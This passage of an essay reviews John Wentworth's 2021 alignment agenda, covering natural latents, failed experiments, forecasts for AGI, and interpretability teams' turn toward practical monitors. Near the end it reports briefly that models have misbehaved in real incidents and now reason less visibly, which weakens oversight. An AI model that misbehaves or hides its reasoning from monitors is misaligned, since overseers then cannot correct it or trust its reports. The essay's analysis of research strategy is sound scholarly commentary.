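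- A *broad* optimum has slopes that cover a large part of the landscape, so a search is more likely to run into it.
- A *robust* optimum remains good when the environment changes slightly.

He thinks these two features account for most of the gap between the agents in existing theory and the agents people observe. In particular, he hopes they explain why evolved and trained systems tend to be modular and goal-directed, to compress information, and to generalize to cases they did not meet during selection.

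Some of these links are easy to believe. If a network can do its job with half of its parameters, the other half can take almost any value, so the solution occupies a large region of parameter space. This would favor simple, compressed solutions. It is much less obvious why a broad peak should produce a system that pursues goals, which is the property that matters most for alignment. *The Plan* proves none of the four. It mentions informal arguments and leaves turning them into mathematics as future work, since Wentworth wanted gears-level understanding.

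A reader asked how evolution or network training could favor robustness, since neither has any memory or any information about how a solution would fare in a different environment. The reply in the thread was that both processes work from many random samples, and a solution that does well on all of them has to tolerate variation. The reader was not satisfied, and argued that if someone secretly decides to change the environment next year, evolution will produce the same organism this year whatever the change is.

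Both points seem correct. Random samples can select for robustness to the kinds of variation in the samples, but not to a change that has never happened before. This limits what a theorem about robust optima could guarantee for AI, because people worry most about how a system will behave in situations unlike its training.

### From theory to working tools

Some years before 2023, Wentworth tested a method for finding an agent's world model inside a physical system. He took equations that biologists had fitted to the food-seeking behavior of *E. coli* and searched them for a very simple probabilistic model. The search was easy to run, but the results were extremely unstable because the method had too few constraints to pick a single answer. He concluded that people rely on further assumptions when they recognize an agent, and that one of these is probably that the variables in the agent's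 model correspond to real things in its environment.

In December 2021, Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions ready to demonstrate by the middle of 2022, but they were not ready by then. He and another researcher tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbors, and this basically failed. He reported that a smaller experiment, which looked for "local" abstractions in an image-generating network, had worked quite well. His theory was advancing faster than he had expected and his practical work more slowly, which he called a possible warning that the theory was losing touch with reality.

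In late 2022 Wentworth thought he had proved that, once the abstraction is known, the remaining details of a system follow a particularly simple type of probability distribution. He planned to base his next algorithms on this result. According to *Natural Abstractions*, the proof was wrong, and by March 2023 he thought there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false.

#### Natural latents

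The main theoretical advance since then is the "natural latent". A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps to explain what they do observe. Take two parts of a system, X₁ and X₂, and a possible summary, Λ. The summary is a natural latent if it meets two conditions, at least approximately:

- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to work out the summary. In symbols, H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0, where H is the uncertainty that remains.
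- *Mediation*: the summary accounts for everything the parts have in common. Once you know it, one part tells you nothing more about the other, so I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) ≈ 0.

For instance, suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time, and two people each toss it 1,000 times. Each person can then tell with near certainty which kind of coin it is. Once they know, one person's tosses don't help in guessing the other's. The kind of coin is therefore a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is roughly one too, because anyone can estimate it from any small region of the gas.

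Both conditions are needed, because redundancy alone would allow a summary that contains too little, even an empty one, and mediation alone would allow one that contains too much, even a complete record of both parts.

In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth wrote that poor handling of approximation had been the biggest problem with his mathematics and that natural latents had basically solved it. Natural latents answer part of the 2023 critique, since their conditions apply to a nearby gear and do not require an infinite chain. But someone still has to divide the system into parts, so the two-particle example remains a problem.

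#### The image editor

Once the theory could handle approximation, Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent three to four months in late 2023 and early 2024 trying to turn it into a product, an image editor. They planned to find the natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let users change them. If natural latents match human concepts, a user should be able to move one person's head, for example, without changing the rest of the picture.

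They deliberately tried the easiest and crudest method at every stage, expecting to learn something useful even if it failed. It failed, and they learned very little. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid flow also produced nothing notable. The hope was to build a simulator that could find the right summary at each scale without a person choosing it.

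The failed editor also makes the 2022 success look less impressive. A reader who asked about the earlier experiment was told that it had used a tiny network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It had done about as well as the later attempt, but the standard for success had been much lower, since any natural-looking change to the picture counted.

Wentworth prefers to test on image networks rather than language models because pixels relate more simply to physical objects than words do, and he wants to learn which patterns exist in the physical world. Some readers thought this was the wrong kind of network to test on. One commenter replied that both kinds presumably learn by much the same laws. Others found text cleaner than images and closer to the concepts people use. Wentworth's choice makes sense if the aim is to discover what a tree is without relying on the word "tree",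 but it delays any test on the language models that most people now want to align.

### Do different minds learn the same concepts?

The thermometer would be most useful if different minds shared the same concepts. *Natural Abstractions* surveyed the evidence for this in 2023 and found it mixed. Image networks with different designs often develop similar internal circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, acquired concepts that human players use. Fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at a particular angle.

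However, Li and colleagues found in 2014 that some features appeared in one network and not in another. McCoy, Min and Linzen reported in 2019 that copies of the language model BERT generalized differently after separate training runs. In 2023 Chughtai, Chan and Nanda trained networks on a task from abstract algebra and found that the networks learned different representations, in different orders, even when they had the same design and received the data in the same order.

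This evidence supports a weak form of the hypothesis much better than a strong one. Minds that deal with the same world clearly overlap in what they represent, but we can't assume that a given network will have a given concept. Alignment requires networks to have a few particular concepts, but most of this evidence concerns lines, textures and chess positions.

Almost none of it came from Wentworth's own theory. The three researchers complained that nearly two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis, there had been no major test. They suspected that ordinary interpretability work was making faster progress on the question. Wentworth replied that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, although not all of it was easy to show to others, and that the details he was still working out were hard to measure. He may well be right, but his reply gives other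 people little reason to share his confidence.

### Starting from the world or from the mind

By the end of 2025, Wentworth had divided the work on natural abstraction into two lines. The "territory-first" line, which includes the Telephone Theorem and natural latents, is the study of which summaries suit physical systems, as energy suits a gas. The "mind-first" line involves training networks of several designs on data from the physical world and looking for regularities in how they store what they learn. It replaced selection theorems as the second half of the research. The hope, as he put it in 2023, is for a "grand theorem" that connects the two lines by showing which structures inside a trained system come to match which structures outside it.

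*The Plan − 2025 Update* describes natural latents as a major foothold and the search for the next one as wide open. The theory can help identify which variables belong in a high-level description of a system, but it helps little with the laws that relate them. It also does not settle how a mind would represent the variables, a gap similar to the one the scrambling example exposed in 2023.

Wentworth also wonders why so many technical descriptions, from circuit plans to dependency graphs, consist of boxes joined by lines. A commenter suggested that human limitations might be the reason. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. If so, some familiar abstractions are natural only for minds about as limited as ours, and a more capable AI might not need them.

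The mind-first line of research is further behind. Its main tool for Wentworth is singular learning theory, which studies how the shape of the loss landscape around good solutions affects what a network learns. The theory is related to his 2021 idea about broad optima but is more exact. He thinks it gives the right picture of learning, although it does not explain how a network represents its environment.

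A commenter on the 2025 update thought that even the picture was probably wrong, because the standard version of the theory describes a learner that considers every point on the landscape at once. Real training uses only local information and moves from one point to a nearby one. If a solution has 1,000 parts that are useless until all are in place, training would have to find it by luck, in a number of steps that grows roughly like *e* to the power 1,000*c*, where *c* is a constant. If the network can instead learn the parts in useful groups of at most 50, the exponent falls to about 50*c*. The commenter had not worked out this argument in detail or tested it, but it implies that a solution can be arbitrarily broad and still never appear if no sequence of small improvements leads to it.

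## The odds, the deadlines and the early reception

In *The Plan*, Wentworth gave himself "better than a 50/50 chance" of finishing before AGI arrived, although developing a theory of abstraction, then a theory of selection, then working tools sounds like several decades of work. His median estimate for AGI was only 10 to 15 years away, between 2031 and 2036.

He called this a gut estimate, based on how much AI had surprised him over the previous decade. His own understanding of the field still suggested that another "AI winter", a period when progress stalls and interest fades, was quite possible. But he trusted that understanding less than he used to, because it had led him to make bad predictions.

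Wentworth also expected alignment to stop being preparadigmatic within about five years and to have a general roadmap and a set of tools by then. He got the figure by "eyeballing" the rate of progress and adding a gut feeling about how close the right concepts were. He thought the change might come from the abstraction thermometer or from a few large selection theorems that people had checked against real systems. He did not expect either route to look plausible to others yet, and his odds did not depend on those two alone. At the very least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, even if no one joined him.

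A year later, Wentworth disclosed that in December 2021 he had privately guessed the whole plan would take about eight years, with three to settle the core concepts and five to make them work in practice, and some overlap between the two. He allowed more time for practice because the first few applications of a theory are the hard ones. For example, once the first field-effect transistor worked, engineers could build other solid-state devices without much new theory. The odds he published in 2021 were lower than this guess would suggest because they allowed for the usual overruns and bad surprises.

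### Do the numbers fit together?

Eight years from December 2021 is the end of 2029, a few years before the median date for AGI. A rough calculation, which is not Wentworth's, shows how much confidence the published odds required. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year that it has not yet arrived, with a median of 12.5 years. The chance that it is still absent after eight years is

2^(−8/12.5) ≈ 0.64.

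For the overall odds to exceed one half, the research would then need a more than 0.5/0.64, or about 78%, chance of succeeding on schedule. The constant yearly chance is a simplification, but it implies a 24% chance of AGI within five years, which is within the 20–30% that Wentworth estimated at the end of 2022 for roughly the same outcome.

A 78% chance is high for a theory that nobody has found yet. Wentworth would not need odds that high if an unfinished theory would be good enough when AGI came early, and he did expect partial progress to be valuable. But in that case, a fair share of his optimism was about the emergency version of the plan, which he hardly described.

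### The 18–24 month rule

Wentworth said timelines mostly didn't matter for his choice of work. He would change strategy substantially only if AGI were about 18 to 24 months away.

Wentworth bases the rule on two beliefs. One is that an extra month spent on basic understanding is worth far more than one spent on anything else, even if the theory is never finished. The other is that it takes a roughly fixed time to "slap something together" from whatever people understand at that point. He expected this to take less than 12 months, but allowed 18–24 for delays and a little iteration.

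If AGI is *T* months away and the final assembly takes *R* months, the best schedule is *T* − *R* months of theory followed by *R* months of building. As long as *T* is larger than *R*, the work to do now is theory, whether someone expects AGI in five years or in twenty.

This argument is good if you know *T*, but nobody does. Under the constant-rate assumption above, there is always about a 10% chance that AGI will arrive within the next two years, perhaps without clear warning. Wentworth partly addressed this in *The Plan − 2023 Version*, where he repeated the rule and added that, ideally, someone would always be working on a fallback in case time ran out, though he did not make that his own main job.

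A reader of the 2021 post pointed out that the schedule also didn't account for other people. The inventor of AGI might not have heard of the solution or believe in it. Somebody would also have to attack the solution to look for weaknesses, and engineers would have to build it into a leading system.

In December 2022, a commenter asked Wentworth how his work was supposed to reach an actual AGI. He answered that planners should treat only their own actions as choices and assume other people will do what they would do anyway. He did not expect any big AI company to become unusually well run. But he thought companies follow intellectual fashion, and that if alignment researchers settled on a paradigm of reading the internal language of neural networks, there was a strong chance the companies would adopt it and do much of the useful work. The five-year forecast therefore mattered for more than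 the speed of research, because a shared paradigm was also his most realistic way of getting the theory to the people who would build AGI.

#### Could AI do the work instead?

People who expect AGI soon often hope to hand alignment research over to AI systems. Wentworth thinks this hope is another reason to work on understanding. He compares the people who would instruct these systems to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other. Learning some geometry would help this client more than finding a better expert. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he adds that people need their own understanding to tell real progress from "slop".

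This seems right for questions where nobody can easily check an answer. It is less convincing for mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof that no person has followed. Even there, someone has to know which theorem would make an AI safer, and that is the kind of judgement Wentworth worries about.

### Why expect to be faster than MIRI?

In *The Plan*, an imagined sceptic points out that the theory of agency had progressed slowly, especially at MIRI, and asks why it should now speed up. Wentworth answers that MIRI had been asking slightly wrong questions. His main example is tiling agents, which MIRI studied through proof systems but he would have used as a first model of evolution.

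Wentworth expected the more general theory to be easier to find, because researchers can study many agents in biology, economics and machine learning but have no AI with provable guarantees to study.

Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent-foundations work at the time, disagreed in the comments. He divided that work into three eras, under Eliezer Yudkowsky until 2013, Benya Fallenstein from 2014 to 2016, and himself from 2017. The people changed almost completely each time, but he said all three groups had aimed at roughly what Wentworth was aiming at, because different thinkers naturally arrive at the subject of agency. He said MIRI's papers gave a misleading impression because ideas tended to become more about AI before publication. He believed "Embedded Agency" had not mentioned AI at all before editing.

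Wentworth agreed that a general theory of agency had always been in the background, but not that it had been the main objective. Yudkowsky's early essays, for example, show considerable understanding of agency, but most are about how people can think more clearly. Garrabrant granted that there might be a real difference over reflection, an agent's reasoning about itself. MIRI had concentrated on agents that can reason this way, which *E. coli* presumably can't do.

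#### Twenty researcher-years

Garrabrant then quantified the disagreement, claiming that Wentworth should learn at least as much from MIRI's lack of progress as if MIRI had done exactly the same work as Wentworth for half as long. He estimated that MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible agent-foundations researchers over the previous decade. That is about 40 researcher-years, which would count as at least 20 under his claim.

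Garrabrant did not think this was a large update. Twenty researcher-years is a small effort for a hard scientific problem, and he thought the problem could easily get much more attention over the next decade, not all of it from Wentworth.

The figure casts more doubt on Wentworth's private schedule than on his public one. A crude rule for problems of unknown difficulty is that spending as much effort again as has already failed gives a 50% chance of success. By this rule, the core theory had an even chance of being solved with another 20 researcher-years, which four people could supply in the five years Wentworth allowed for a paradigm. One person working for the three years in his private estimate would have had a chance of about 3/23, or 13%. The rule ignores everything MIRI had learned and treats all researchers as equal, so 13% is probably too low. But Wentworth clearly needed his questions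 to be much better than MIRI's, and the exchange doesn't establish that they were.

Garrabrant also said he endorsed Wentworth's research, noting that he was arguing it resembled his own. He expected them to disagree about what to do once the confusion about agency was gone. Neither had written that part of his plan yet.

### Praise, doubts and a worry about secrecy

LessWrong's moderators "curated" the post, selecting it for wider attention. In their notice, they wrote that few people pursue agendas for the whole alignment problem and even fewer write them up clearly. They also singled out the exchange with Garrabrant. Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland linked to the post in their August 2022 survey of what technical alignment researchers were doing and why.

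In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2021, one reviewer gave "The Plan" +9, the strongest positive vote. The reviewer liked its list of confusions and its answers to common objections, and felt able to take up the plan and make some progress, which is real praise in a field with few people. The reviewer and the moderators mostly welcomed a clear plan, and neither endorsed Wentworth's odds.

Other readers thought the foundations were weaker than Wentworth acknowledged. One had argued that vapor bubbles "maximizing their volume" in a pot of boiling water are not different in kind from bacteria that swim towards sugar. If so, there may be no answer to what *E. coli* wants. Another was surprised that so much thought had gone into agency with so little attention to the past 50 years of philosophy of mind, where many had concluded that some of these questions were too hard or badly posed.

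Another worry was that if abstraction is a bottleneck for understanding minds, a theory of it might also help somebody build an unaligned AGI. Wentworth replied that he took this seriously enough to have considered keeping the work secret. He published because he thought openness was a strong net benefit compared with the existing situation, in which AI systems were "giant inscrutable vectors" of numbers, though another AI winter could have changed his mind.

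That answer makes sense if capable AI is coming anyway, since a delay in understanding would then do more harm than a small speed-up in building. But when he explained his timelines in 2022, he declined to list the technical hurdles he thought stood between neural networks and human-level ability, because a list could help people clear them.

### Five years later

The post will be five years old on 10 December 2026. The table compares its main forecasts, and two that Wentworth made later, with what has happened since.

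| Forecast | Made in | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Core theory in about 3 years | 2021, privately | Missed; at the end of 2025 Wentworth was still looking for the next main piece |
| A working paradigm in about 5 years | 2021 | He had largely given up on one for the whole field by the end of 2024 |
| Whole plan in about 8 years | 2021, privately | Runs until the end of 2029 |
| Median of 10–15 years to AGI | 2021 | Still open |
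| 40% chance that alignment research converges on decoding networks' internal language within 1–2 years | 2022 | It did not converge in that time |
| A likely AI winter within about a year, if reasoning models proved overhyped | 2024 | No winter came |

In a December 2022 update, Wentworth thought that he was on schedule or slightly ahead. He, Paul Christiano and Garrabrant had all reached roughly the same theoretical problem of how to match an AI's concepts to things in the world, and interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it through experiments. He thought this looked like the start of a paradigm. The curator who featured the update called it one of the most hopeful things they had read in some time.

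Two years later the hope was mostly gone. In *The Plan − 2024 Update* he put the chance of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%", without a firm number, citing the lack of a paradigm. He and David Lorell now expected to do more of the work themselves, and estimated that they needed to be three or four times as productive to feel on track. Wentworth thought this was possible. Working with Lorell had already tripled his output by his estimate, and they could still gain from having a product whose users would show them how well the theory worked.

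Some readers of the 2025 update saw little sign of such a jump. One complained that progress looked slow for people who claimed to be that close. Another estimated that about 10,000 people in history had each added at least as much to our understanding of concepts, and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy. The same commenter ranked Wentworth very likely among the top ten people for publicly visible understanding of alignment, so the doubt was about whether a short, definitive theory exists. If it doesn't, the plan will miss its schedule even if two people triple their output.

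#### Where interpretability went

Wentworth gave his 2022 forecast a 40% probability, so its failure is weak evidence against his judgement. The direction interpretability research has taken since is more informative. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. It now works on problems that stand directly in the way of AGI going well, and measures its progress by experiment.

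Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim for a full account of how networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Another is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and these need to be explained.

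These teams now share a standard of progress, which is part of what makes a paradigm, but it is not the standard Wentworth hoped for. In 2022 he wrote that a label in ordinary language, with no mathematical structure attached, was approximately useless as an interpretation of what a network represents. Lindsey emphasizes practical tools, including monitors that inspect a network's internal activity directly, and argues that improving, evaluating and deploying them has become more urgent. Such tools could prove useful without refuting Wentworth, who wanted interpretations that hold up when an AI is very capable. As he predicted, the companies have followed the field's prevailing direction, but that direction has led away from his theory.

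#### When the rule comes due

At the end of 2024, Wentworth had two timelines for AGI, depending on whether the excitement about OpenAI's reasoning models was justified. These models, o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before they answer. His median guess was that the excitement was overblown. In that case, AGI would need another advance as large as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind modern language models, and might be about ten years away. If the excitement was justified, he expected AI to reach "criticality", the point where it can improve itself across the board without help, in about two to three years (December 2026 to December 2027).

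Recent evidence favors the shorter path. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Roughly, this is when an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers and no humans than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

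Lifland and colleagues' largest piece of evidence is an estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. The estimate comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues also ran several simple extrapolations, most of which point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and acknowledge that their modeling may contain errors, but they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion.

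On these dates, the change of strategy is already overdue. Under the 18–24 month rule, counting back from the end of 2027, Wentworth should have switched between the end of 2025 and the middle of 2026. Someone following the rule could also easily miss the time to switch. In August 2026, the most aggressive forecaster in the group gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, about 28 months away. By November, all of them thought it would probably arrive within 14 months. A person who trusted these forecasters would have thought it too early to switch in August, and after a single update would have had less than 18 months left.

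Wentworth may not share these forecasts. His 2025 update gives no new odds or date for AGI, and a reader who asked about his timelines suggested a middle case of about five years to criticality. In that update, he and Lorell planned to keep working on foundational questions "until very late in the game", but they didn't say how many months that meant. Wentworth was more specific in the 2021 post, writing that with two years left, he would spend a few more months on his algorithms for extracting abstractions before turning to interpretability. The image editor was his most serious attempt to use such algorithms, and it did not work.
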